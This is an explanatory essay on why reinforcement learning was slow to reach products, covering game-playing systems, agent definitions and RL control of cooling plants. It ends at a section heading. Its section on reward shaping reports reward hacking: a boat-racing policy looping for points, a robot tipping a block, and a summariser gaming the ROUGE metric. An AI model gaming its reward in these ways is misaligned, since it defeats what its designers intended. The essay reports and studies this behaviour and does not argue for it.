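# Why reinforcement learning was slow to reach the market, and what that shows about the competitiveness of AI agents

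## What reinforcement learning, tools and agents are

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by letting it act, scoring the results and making well-scored behaviour more likely. During the 2010s researchers combined RL with deep neural networks to create deep RL, which soon produced famous victories. In October 2015 a deep RL program beat the European champion at the board game Go, a feat that many experts had thought decades away, according to insideHPC's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

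Commercial uses were much harder to find. Gradient Flow, a publication on data and AI, reported at the start of 2018 that few organisations had identified a use for RL. That February, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, the robotics researcher Alex Irpan (2018) looked for real products that relied on deep RL and found two projects, both at Google. One reduced the power consumption of data centres, and the other, AutoML Vision, helped to design image classifiers. A year later, in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) still found uptake on real-world problems "much slower" than progress in simulation.

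Irpan saw two possible explanations: deep RL was not yet robust enough for wide use, or, less likely, the people who had made it work were keeping quiet. In *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, a research group at the Technion in Israel described the gloomier view that RL works only with huge amounts of data and on problems where a system can overfit the test. The group saw no sign that this view was wrong.

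Some people took the shortage of RL products as evidence about AI agents in general. RL is the branch of machine learning most concerned with acting, so perhaps its poor showing meant that buyers want systems that predict and advise, and prefer to act themselves. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "reinforcement learning", "tool" and "agent" mean.

### A thermostat that learns

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues put a thermostat at the simple end of the systems that RL might control and a self-driving car at the other. Suppose a thermostat reads a room's temperature (the state) once an hour and either runs the heater or leaves it off (the action). An hour of heating warms the room by 2 °C, and an hour without heating cools it by 1 °C. At the end of each hour the thermostat receives a numerical reward. It gains 10 points if the room is at 18 °C or above and loses 3 points if the heater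 ran. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. It may involve chance, and the usual notation for the probability that policy π chooses action a in state s is π(a|s).

An ordinary thermostat has a policy too, one that an engineer wrote. A learning thermostat starts with a policy close to random. Training software records what followed each action and raises the probability of the actions that led to high totals. The total that counts is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

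J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward for the first hour, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all the random outcomes that could occur while the policy is running.

For example, an episode might last three hours and start at 15 °C, with γ = 0.9 and the policy "heat below 18 °C, otherwise leave the heater off". In the first hour the heater runs and the room reaches 17 °C, which is still too cold, so the reward is −3. In the second hour the heater runs again, the room reaches 19 °C and the reward is 10 − 3 = 7. In the third hour the heater stays off, the room cools to 18 °C and the reward is 10. The discounted sum is −3 + 0.9 × 7 + 0.81 × 10 = 11.4, and no other sequence of three actions does better. If somebody opens a window during the second hour, however, the room stays at 17 °C and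 the policy heats in the third hour as well. The rewards are then −3, −3 and 7, and the discounted sum is −0.03. If this happens one time in five, the expected value is 0.8 × 11.4 + 0.2 × (−0.03), or about 9.1.

Heating in the first hour loses 3 points and earns nothing until later. A policy that maximised only the immediate reward would therefore never turn the heater on, and would score zero. Much of the point of RL is to take such delayed consequences into account. The designer's choice of reward matters just as much. If an hour of heating lost 12 points instead of 3, the best policy over these three hours would be to let the room go cold.

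Supervised learning, the method behind the image classifiers of the time, trains a network to reproduce correct answers. For a thermostat, these might come from a log of a careful householder's choices: at 15 °C, on; at 17 °C, on; at 19 °C, off. The designers don't have to define a reward, and the household doesn't have to put up with a cold room while the system experiments. But the result will rarely be much better than the householder, and the log contains no examples at temperatures the householder never allowed. RL can go beyond its designers' own skill, but a score gives it much less information than a correct answer would, because it shows how well things went and not what the right action would have been. The data also depend on what the policy is doing at the time.

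This makes training erratic. Irpan trained a policy to balance a simulated pendulum, a tiny problem with a helpful reward. He did ten runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. Seven runs worked, which counted as success by the standards of deep RL. If a supervised program had failed in three runs out of ten, Irpan would have been sure that the code had a bug.

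### Three meanings of "agent"

Textbooks on RL call anything that learns from reward an agent, so the learning thermostat counts as one. Turner objects to this usage in *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*. Researchers were calling policies agents as early as 1995, well before deep learning, so the name doesn't come from any discovery about what deep RL produces. A trained network may plan towards a goal, or it may only react to particular situations. Turner compares calling it an agent before anyone has checked to a detective calling a suspect a criminal. A critic replied in the comments that changing a textbook term would take more effort than explaining, when it matters, that RL agents need not plan. The disagreement is partly about wording, because Turner also leans towards the view that RL combines a network's existing abilities to pursue goals.

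The products of RL need not act on the world. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that researchers have used RL to design neural networks and to train the part of a vision network that chooses which regions of an image to process.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. This definition ignores how the system was trained, which usually matters less to a buyer than what the system does. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI agents, includes the same condition in a narrower definition, which also requires a language model, a persistent state, plans of several steps and the use of outside software. A tool gives predictions or advice and leaves each action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew this distinction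 in the early 2010s in passages that Gwern Branwen quotes in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Both kinds of program calculate which action would score best on some measure, but a tool displays the answer, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who may ignore it.

In practice, agents have different degrees of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes five levels by the role the user still plays, and treats the level as a design decision that need not follow from the system's capability. A developer can have the same model stop for approval at every step or run to the end. The definition of "agent" is not settled either. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, reserves the word for full autonomy and notes that most AI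 agents fall short of it.

Writers on the long-term risks of AI often imagine something much larger, a single agent that pursues broad, long-term goals across many kinds of task. Such an open-ended agent might take on the job of making a company prosper and handle its research, hiring and finances for years. Drexler contrasts this kind of agent with AI services, which are systems that do bounded tasks with bounded resources. A service may well be an agent too. A driverless taxi, for example, makes thousands of decisions without asking anyone, but its task ends when the passenger gets out.

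RL maximises a reward, which can look like a goal, but Drexler disputes that this leads naturally to open-ended agents. In current practice, training software uses the reward as a signal to adjust a policy, and engineers rescale it whenever that helps. When DeepMind trained systems on several Atari games at once, it could not simply add up the raw scores from different games, as it could have if they measured a single thing of value. Drexler still thinks RL could be dangerous, and gives the example of an RL-driven system with access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts.

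A system can easily have some of these properties without the others. A language model that answers medical questions may owe part of its skill to RL, but a doctor reads the answer and decides what to do. Drexler's later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, lists medical question answering, translation and summarising among the services that language models provide. A trading program can follow rules that a programmer wrote by hand, with no learning, and still send orders faster than anyone could approve them. The American firm Knight Capital, which Branwen mentions, suffered heavy losses when its trading software went wrong faster than its staff could step in. *ASTELD* would class a hand-written program as traditional automation and not as an AI agent, but such a program shows that a system can act without approval even if it was not trained with RL. A robot that has learned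 to fold towels from recordings of a human operator is another example. Its training was supervised and used no reward, and nobody approves its movements one by one.

| System | RL training | Acts without step-by-step approval | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning thermostat | Yes | Yes | The temperature of one room |
| Question-answering language model | Yes, in part | No | One question at a time |
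| Scripted trading program | No | Yes | One trading strategy |
| Robot that imitates an operator | No | Yes | One manual task |

None of the four is an open-ended agent. The language-model agents that companies sell in 2026 combine RL training with action, but either can occur without the other.

### Frozen policies and continuing learning

A thermostat could do all its learning at the factory, in simulated houses, and ship with a fixed policy, or it could keep learning in the customer's home. The maker can test a fixed policy exactly as the customer will get it, but the thermostat cannot adjust if new windows change how fast the room cools. A thermostat that keeps learning can adjust, but only by experimenting, which may leave the room cold for an evening. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe the same difficulty in industrial systems, where a policy in training has to perform reasonably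 well and act safely from the start.

They also describe a middle course. Engineers train a first policy on the existing controller's logs, run that policy unchanged for a while, train a second policy on the resulting records, and repeat the process. A system's owners usually require a minimum level of performance before they let even the first policy run on it.

Research has mostly aimed at policies that no longer change once training ends. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts among the field's dogmas the treatment of learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. Whether a system keeps learning also affects how well the word "agent" fits it. Another participant in the discussion of Turner's essay proposed that an agent is a system that effectively pursues a goal in an unknown environment. A system that keeps learning fits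 that description better than a frozen policy, which may be useless outside the environment in which it trained. For a count of products, however, the thermostat with a frozen policy is as much a result of RL as the one that keeps learning.

### Deployment, competitiveness and lag

Commercial deployment means regular use in a product or operation that someone pays for, not a demonstration or a pilot. Irpan found several cases that did not meet this definition or could not be classified. Audi had shown a self-driving model car at a research conference and said that it used deep RL. Irpan thought finance companies were surely experimenting with deep RL but had strong reasons to hide their findings.

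A system is competitive if buyers who are free to choose prefer it to the alternatives, after accounting for all costs and risks. Deployment is an imperfect measure of this. A company may run its own invention at a loss because it values the research, and regulation or a shortage of engineers can keep a better system out of use. A system also has to be compared with what buyers already have. A learning thermostat that saves a little fuel competes with a cheap dial thermostat, and the savings have to justify a price that covers the engineers who tuned the reward, as well as the risk of an occasional cold night.

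The delay in bringing a method to market runs from the first demonstration that it can do a task close to one people would pay for until its regular paid use. A victory at Go is too far from running a factory to count as the starting point for that use. Every technology takes time to reach the market, so a delay is a lag only if comparable methods were quicker. Irpan compared deep reinforcement learning (RL) with image classification, which used the same kind of deep networks. In 2018, anyone with a classification problem could take a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, and it would probably do well. The makers of the television comedy *Silicon Valley* had built a working app that recognised hot dogs, as a joke. Irpan had trouble imagining the same happening with deep RL. By that standard, deep RL was late, unless many firms were using it secretly.

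RL is the branch of machine learning that trains systems to act, and after years of effort it had produced few products. One can conclude from this that AI agents are not competitive with tools only by treating RL, a training method, as the same thing as agency, a way of operating. The conclusion would count against Branwen, who expects agents to displace tools, and might seem to support Drexler, who expects bounded services to leave little need for open-ended agents.

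## Game-playing systems and the expectations they raised

Much of the optimism about RL in the 2010s came from games. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built a program that learned to play Atari video games, and then built AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion. OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, followed with OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2.

RL had raised hopes before. In the early 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon taught itself backgammon and reached a superhuman level, but the same method was less successful at chess, Go and draughts. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reports that many people then came to believe backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the random dice rolls helped the program explore more positions.

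### Atari, Go and Dota 2

DeepMind's Atari player received only the images on the screen, and its reward was the change in the game's score. A neural network estimated a value Q(s, a) for each joystick action, meaning the discounted total of future rewards to expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, training pulled the estimate towards a target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

This is the reward for the move plus the discounted value of the best move in the next state, s′. If a move scored 1 point, the best next move had an estimated value of 10 and γ was 0.9, the target was 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A current estimate of 8 would then rise a little. At first the program chose every move at random. Over the first million frames the share of random moves fell to one in ten, and the rest of the time the program chose the move with the highest estimated value.

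After 10 million frames of training, the program beat a human expert on three of the seven games that Mnih and colleagues tried. By 2015 DeepMind had extended the method, now called DQN (deep Q-network), to 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that DQN performed at over 75% of a professional player's level on more than half of them. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained the program separately on each one.

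AlphaGo learned from human games as well as by trial and error. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network on about 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. They then improved it by RL, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The network played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself in one day on 50 graphics processors, and the improved version won more than 80% of its games against the original. To train a second network to predict the winner from a given position, the team took one position from each of over 30 million newly generated games, more than a person playing ten games a day could finish in 8,000 years.

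During a match AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations, using one network to suggest moves and another to judge the resulting positions. A network trained only to imitate people was better at suggesting moves than one further trained with RL, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. RL helped mainly with judging positions. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) puts the audience at over 200 million.

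Dota 2 is harder for a computer than Go in several respects. Two teams of five "heroes" fight over a map that neither side can see in full, and a match takes about 45 minutes. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made roughly 20,000 decisions per match, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. OpenAI (2019) put the program's total experience at about 45,000 years of play, gained over ten months. In April 2019 it beat the world champions by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Those wins include 3,140 games in which the human side gave up early, but the program also won about 99% of the games that both sides finished.

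OpenAI had simplified the task. The program could handle only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, relied on hand-written scripts to buy its equipment, and received the state of the game as a list of numbers instead of reading it from a screen. When OpenAI tried a pool of up to 25 heroes, the program did not improve fast enough to reach professional level before the championship match.

### What people expected to follow

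Kumaran and Hassabis thought the Atari technology should help Google build "more useful products". They imagined asking the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. A year later, in *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) hoped that because the methods were general-purpose, they could one day help model the climate and analyse complex diseases.

O'Reilly's *Practical applications of reinforcement learning in industry*, a survey written at the start of 2018, found more uses than Irpan did, partly because it included every kind of RL, while Irpan was looking only for deep RL. It covered robots, factory machinery, tutoring software, medical treatment, chatbots, advertising and finance. Most of its examples were research projects or early products from startups, but a few were further along. The bank JPMorgan Chase was using a system called LOXM to execute trades, and Microsoft had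 begun offering its cloud customers an internal system that recommended content and placed advertisements. The survey's author had also met other traders who had evaluated RL and seen no reason to go beyond small pilots.

O'Reilly also acknowledged that RL needed a lot of data, that even specialists had trouble reproducing published results, and that the method might not yet suit critical systems that required continuous control. Bonsai, a startup that sold RL tools to industry, suggested considering RL where a company already used simulations because its process was too complex or dangerous for trial and error. O'Reilly still concluded in the survey that readers might soon benefit from RL. The evidence it had collected made this a reasonable guess for a few narrow uses but a much weaker one for medicine or education.

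### Why games suit trial and error

A laboratory can replay a game at almost no expense, running thousands of copies at once, day and night, and a defeat damages nothing. A thermostat that makes one decision an hour in a real house would need 114 years to make a million, and its mistakes would leave the household cold for much of that time.

Games also come with an exact score. Irpan pointed out that in Atari the goal is to get as many points as possible, so researchers never have to define a reward. The backpacking trip has no such score, and two travellers might disagree about whether the same plan was good. Neither would want to take a thousand bad trips to train the software.

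Games have another advantage, which is that a program learning Breakout trains in the same environment where it will be tested. A simulated factory only approximates a real one, and a policy may learn to rely on the differences between them. In two-sided games, a program can also play against itself, so it has an opponent of about its own strength throughout training.

Irpan wrote that most of these conditions make learning easier, and used them to explain a success outside games. Google researchers had trained an RL system to design neural networks, with each network's accuracy as the reward. The reward was exact, measured what the researchers wanted, and reflected even a rise from 70% to 71%. The system found excellent designs after 12,800 attempts, whereas many other tasks took millions. Google's AutoML, which Irpan counted among the few real products, also used RL to design neural networks.

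### Irpan's critique

Deep RL used an enormous amount of data in games, where data was easy to generate. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six improvements to DQN and tested the result on 57 Atari games, scoring each on a scale where random play is 0% and a human expert is 100%. Irpan read off the paper's chart that the combined system took about 18 million frames to reach a median score of 100%. At 60 frames a second, this is 83 hours of play, for games that most people pick up within a few minutes. The previous record was 70 million frames. The 2015 version of DQN had not reached 100% after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play.

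The comparison with people is a little unfair, because a person playing Breakout for the first time already knows how a ball bounces. Even so, the high number of trials matters to a company that has to pay for each one.

Other methods also often got better results than RL. Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of moves in a copy of the game before choosing one, easily beat the RL system DQN at Atari. Irpan also compared two ways of making simulated robots run. DeepMind had used RL and 6,400 hours of processor time. An older system used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a model of the physics. It needed no training and worked out its movements in near real time on 2012 hardware. Boston Dynamics, the best-known robot maker, also relied mostly on classical methods. Irpan acknowledged that the planners had an advantage because they could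 use a perfect model of the game or the physics, while the RL systems could not. This matters for a scientific comparison of learning methods, but an engineer who has a good model will use it.

Trained policies were also narrow. In one of Irpan's experiments, a policy learned to do well in a simple two-player game against a perfect opponent but did worse when the opponent made mistakes. In another group's game of laser tag, players trained together performed well, but performance fell when the researchers paired players from separate training runs that differed only in their random seed. The differences between customers are likely to be larger.

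### The exploration problem

An RL system can't learn from success until it has succeeded once. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with 10 possible actions at each step, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, so a player that chooses at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ tries on average. At a million tries a second, a simulator would need about three million years. Until the first success, every try scores zero, so the training software has no information about which actions are better.

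Few real tasks are this bad, because many different sequences of actions usually work. Some Atari games come close. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to carry out many actions before collecting the first reward, and Hessel and colleagues used the game to illustrate the limits of exploring by occasional random moves. Go also gives no reward until the end, but in self-play one side wins every game, so even two very bad players produce useful information.

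One remedy is to start the learner closer to the goal. Hosu and Rebedea (*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, 2016) began training runs from points saved during human play, and got much better results in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, another very difficult game. In the 20-step task, a learner that starts after the eighteenth correct action has only two left to find, and will succeed on average once in 100 tries. AlphaGo also avoided starting from random play by first learning to imitate human moves, and pretraining later did the same for language models.

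The other common remedy is reward shaping, in which designers add rewards for partial progress. In the 20-step task, they might pay the learner each time it completes a certain number of correct steps. If it reliably repeats whatever has already earned a reward, the average number of tries falls very quickly:

| Reward arrives after every | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| 20 steps (at the goal only) | 10²⁰ |
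| 10 steps | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 steps | 400,000 |
| 1 step | 200 |

With a reward every five steps, for instance, the learner has to find four short sequences, and each takes 10⁵ tries on average. Real learners forget and make mistakes, so the actual numbers would be higher, but the effect is large enough to determine whether a task is possible at all. OpenAI Five depended on shaping. The objective was to win, but the program also received rewards for events such as collecting resources and the deaths of characters. Berner and colleagues wrote this reward function at the start of the project from their knowledge of Dota 2, and found that the additional rewards were important for successful training.

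### What shaping costs

Designers can reward partial progress only if they know what progress looks like, and they may get it wrong. Irpan's best-known example is a policy that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The intended goal was to finish the race, but the game gave points for passing checkpoints and for collecting items that make the boat faster. The policy learned to collect these items over and over, which scored more than finishing. If, for example, finishing took a minute and earned 10 points, while a five-second loop past the items earned 2, a minute of looping would earn 24.

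This is reward hacking, in which the policy gets a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Details that look harmless can cause it. Another team wanted a simulated robot arm to lift a red Lego block and stack it on a blue one. For the lifting stage, they based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face. The policy learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. A colleague of Irpan's had a simpler problem with a program that was learning to cross a room. Penalties were common, and leaving the room ended the episode without one, so the program learned to leave as quickly as it could.

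The case closest to a product came from the software company Salesforce, whose researchers used RL to train a model to summarise documents. They trained it to maximise ROUGE, an automatic measure of how far a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. The model had the highest ROUGE score of any they tried, but some of its summaries broke into fragments of a word or two. Salesforce ended up using a different model. O'Reilly had cited this project as a sign that text summarising might bring RL new users.

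Irpan thought reward hacking was less common than policies getting stuck on a poor solution and failing to explore further. In one example, a simulated two-legged runner was sensibly rewarded for forward speed, but it ended up pushing itself along on its back. Irpan guessed that it had learned to fall forward early in training, and that moving upside down was then easier to learn than getting up and running.

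Designers can remove many loopholes by going back to a single reward at the goal, but this brings back the exploration problem. Alternatively, they can keep adding reward terms and adjusting their weights until the policy works as intended, as the Lego team apparently did. Irpan had sometimes found this tuning necessary but never felt that he learned anything from it. A company has to pay specialists to do it, and they may have to repeat the work for the next task.

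### Atari after 2018

Researchers have since made a great deal of progress on Atari. In 2020 a system succeeded at all 57 games, using an extra controller to manage its learning, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Other researchers worked on learning from less play. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) explains that their usual test, Atari 100k, allows 400,000 frames in each of 26 games. That is under two hours of play per game, and one forty-fifth of the 18 million frames that Rainbow needed.

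Many recent systems learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what the game will do next, and the policy then practises inside that model. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) compares several systems, and the best averaged 156.6% of human level across the 26 games. A few very high scores pull that average up. The median, which is the measure Irpan used, was only 71.3%, so by that measure the system was still below human level after two hours. The two tests use different sets of games, 26 in one and 57 in the other, so their results cannot be compared exactly, but the improvement since 2017 is clearly large. Systems have also become less narrow. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 110.4% of human level for a single model that plays all the games.

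Exploration is still a weak point. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. A random player will almost never score within 400,000 frames. People average 30 points, and DyMoDreamer scored 6.4. Of the five other systems in its comparison, one scored 33 and four scored nothing. *NASDAQ* (2026), a newer method unrelated to the stock exchange, had similarly uneven results. It averaged 13 points in Freeway, with a margin of error from 0 to 25.

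It is hard to trace any product to this line of work. Learning from two hours of experience instead of 83 would be very useful where training wears out a machine or may harm a patient, but the researchers demonstrated it in games, where more play was always available. They achieved the reduction partly by doing more computation on each frame. *Mixture-of-World Models* needed about 3.5 hours on a powerful graphics card for each game, roughly twice as long as the play.

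AlphaGo has had more influence, though more on science than on products. Hassabis's account of that influence ten years later is mostly about research: AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learned mainly from known protein structures rather than by trial and reward, so it is better evidence of DeepMind's ambitions after AlphaGo than of what RL can do. Hassabis also credits AlphaGo with some of the techniques in Google's Gemini language models.

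The most direct commercial use was modest. Google DeepMind lists compressing YouTube videos among the practical problems that AlphaGo's successors have solved. Compression is much like a game because software can compress the same video repeatedly, measure the size and quality of each result, and discard the failures before anyone watches them.

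## Cooling plants and factories

Software can discard a badly compressed video, but a bad setting in a cooling plant wastes electricity and may overheat the building. Factories and large buildings had also run automatically for decades before anyone proposed using RL, so RL usually had to beat another automatic system and only occasionally a person adjusting valves.

### The controllers already in place

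The commonest controller in industry is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. It measures the gap e between a reading and its target, the setpoint, and adjusts a valve or motor by the amount

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

The three terms depend on the current gap, the accumulated gap and how fast the gap is changing. An engineer tunes the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ for the equipment. A well-tuned controller can hold a plant's chilled water at 6 °C, but it cannot calculate whether 7 °C would be cheaper.

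In a large building, hand-written rules, which the trade calls a sequence of operations, usually determine which machines run and at what setpoints. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains that good rules take a long time to write, because the best combination of setpoints depends on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs. Chemical plants often add advanced process control, typically a form of the model predictive control that did so well with Irpan's simulated robots. Model predictive control needs an accurate model of the process and engineers who keep that model up to date.

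Microsoft's *Bringing Autonomy to Industrial Control Systems* (2020), a white paper for a product that competed with classical controllers, complains that operators had to retune these controllers by hand, for instance when a bulldozer moved from sand to rock. It also claims that they could pursue only one goal at a time. That is unfair to predictive controllers, which can weigh energy against output in a single formula. Classical controllers are cheap, and a technician can usually find out why one acted as it did. They also act all day without human approval. A plant manager who keeps them and turns down RL has therefore chosen one automatic system over another, which doesn't show a preference for systems that only give advice.

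### Google's move from advice to control

Google's first AI system for cooling data centres only recommended settings. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how a team from DeepMind and Google trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the site's future power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computers. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could reject settings likely to break the plant's limits.

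In a live test, the system consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, which reduced the overhead, or all the energy the building uses beyond its computers, by 15%. At a hypothetical site where the computers use 100 units of energy and the total is 120, the overhead would fall from 20 units to 17, and total consumption would fall by 2.5%.

The operators learned some useful habits from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar energy savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced a version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read the sensors, predicted the effects of many possible actions, chose the action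 with the lowest expected energy use among those that met the safety constraints, and sent it to the plant.

Google gave the system eight safety mechanisms. The software discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence. It then checked the chosen action against the operators' list of constraints, and the plant's local control system checked it again. Operators could return to the old rules at any time. Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, even though this reduced the savings.

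Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12% to about 30%, measured against the sites' own performance before AI control. This comparison is weaker evidence than a side-by-side test, because the weather, the equipment and the staff's habits can change from one year to the next.

The operators had used a tool and asked for an agent to do the same job, which is relevant to the wider argument about agents. But this account comes from the system's developers, and Google was its own customer, so no outside buyer had to be persuaded.

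### The Trane trial

DeepMind and Google did a better test when they tried a related system, BCOOLER, at two sites that Google did not operate. They worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems. One site was a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

BCOOLER's state was a list of 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines were on. Its action was a set of 12 settings, and its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over the next five minutes. It also had to respect 59 constraints on its actions, which it could never break, and 24 on later sensor readings. Meeting those 24 depended on predictions, and the building managers tolerated a few violations.

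At each step the software generated up to 100,000 permitted actions. A group of neural networks, each with a different random starting point, predicted the energy use and sensor readings that would follow each action. Where the networks disagreed, BCOOLER treated the prediction as uncertain. It removed any action that might break a constraint on this cautious reading, and scored the rest as

score = −(predicted power) − α × (uncertainty)

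where α sets the degree of caution. Suppose that α is 1, that action A should use 400 kW with an uncertainty of 10, and that action B should use 380 kW with an uncertainty of 40. A scores −410 and B scores −420, so BCOOLER picks A. A third action might need only 370 kW but warm the water to 8.8 °C, with an uncertainty of 0.4, when the limit is 9 °C. BCOOLER would drop it before scoring. Occasionally the software explored by adding the uncertainty instead of subtracting it, which favours B, since trying B would teach it more.

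### Learning without a simulator

The team had no accurate simulator of either plant. Building a physical model takes substantial work that owners of older buildings can seldom justify, and Luo and colleagues saw RL's ability to work without one as an advantage over model predictive control. But BCOOLER then had to learn from the plants themselves, at about 300 readings a day, and the managers expected it to match the existing controller within a few weeks. A month at a Trane site yielded about 10,000 training examples, while Google's own system had more than 80 million by July 2018.

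The existing controller had left less than a year of records, and because it followed fixed rules, it had chosen many of the same settings throughout. The networks could therefore predict energy use quite well from the weather and the load while ignoring the actions, which made them useless for choosing actions. The householder's log in the thermostat example has the same defect.

The engineers wrote a few dozen tests to detect the problem, based on their knowledge of cooling. One checked whether a network predicted that running two chillers at low load would waste energy. They then cut the 176 available measurements down to 50 and gave each part of the network only the relevant inputs. They eventually trained only on BCOOLER's own exploratory data, although the old controller had produced roughly ten times as much data.

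Specifying the constraints was another large job. Building managers can easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list every one in advance. Some of the first constraints contradicted one another and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. The engineers also gave up on having BCOOLER learn how many chillers to run, and wrote rules for that decision by hand. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the decision required a much longer forecast than the others.

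### What the trial measured

BCOOLER and Trane's controller alternated daily for three months. The team ignored the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building, and stayed within its comfort constraints about as often as Trane's controller did.

The engineers had tuned Trane's rules while preparing the sites, so BCOOLER might save more at an ordinary plant. It did best in cool weather and at low load, and less well when the machines were close to full capacity and left it fewer choices. It saved energy partly by running the cooling towers harder, which let the chillers use less power and lowered the total. Each test covered only part of a year, and the team fixed software faults along the way, so not all of the steady improvement over the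 three months can be attributed to learning.

This is good evidence that RL can beat competent hand-written rules, but we can learn little from it about the market. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

### Whether the Google systems were RL

The 2016 system was supervised learning by the usual definition. Its networks learned to predict from records, and people acted on the results. Google had announced only this version when Irpan named data-centre cooling as one of two real products of deep RL, so on the public evidence that example was doubtful.

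It is less clear whether the 2018 system was RL. Gamble and Gao did not call it RL when they announced it. Luo and colleagues later did, and described its algorithm as similar to BCOOLER's. Phaidra, the company Jim Gao later co-founded, also calls the Google work RL on its page *Built on operational expertise*. The economics survey counts the Trane trial as RL but leaves out Google's data centres until a public primary source shows that the controller was RL and not predictive control.

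The two methods are closely related, since both forecast the results of possible actions before choosing one. BCOOLER's networks estimated the energy use that would follow an action if the current policy continued afterwards, which is the kind of value that DQN learned for Atari. BCOOLER then followed a textbook RL procedure in which it chose the best action by that estimate, collected a day of data, retrained and repeated the process. But its learned estimates covered only the next 15 minutes, or three decisions, so it made little use of RL's ability to handle long-delayed consequences. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) used both names for a single system that learned within a few hours to regulate air on a Google server floor.

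If the 2018 system worked as Luo and colleagues describe, it seems fair to call it a simple form of RL. Its savings are still poor evidence for the more ambitious methods that won at Go and Dota 2.

### What a saving has to pay for

Luo and colleagues found no ready-made RL algorithm, and they concluded that large-scale use would require much less engineering at each new site. Whether a buyer can afford the engineering depends on the size of the electricity bill it reduces. The following illustrative calculation uses only invented inputs. It assumes electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour and a saving of 5%.

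| | One large building | Operator of many data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Average power used for cooling | 500 kW | 100 MW |
| Yearly cost of that power | $438,000 | $87.6 million |
| Yearly saving at 5% | $21,900 | $4.38 million |
| Yearly upkeep of the RL system | $20,000 | $1 million |
| Initial engineering | $300,000 | $3 million |
| Time to recover the initial cost | 158 years | 11 months |

The system performs equally well in both columns. For an ordinary building, cheaper installation would help more than a better algorithm. If the building saved 13%, as the better Trane site did, it would recover its money in about eight years, which is still a long time for software that needs maintenance. If instead the engineering cost fell to $30,000 and the upkeep to $5,000, the system would pay for itself in under two years, even with the 5% saving.

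Some of the work carries over between sites. After finding faulty sensors and mismatched units at the first Trane site, the team made a checklist that sped up work at the second. But each site still had different equipment, and managers with different views on what the plant must never do.

### Project Bonsai

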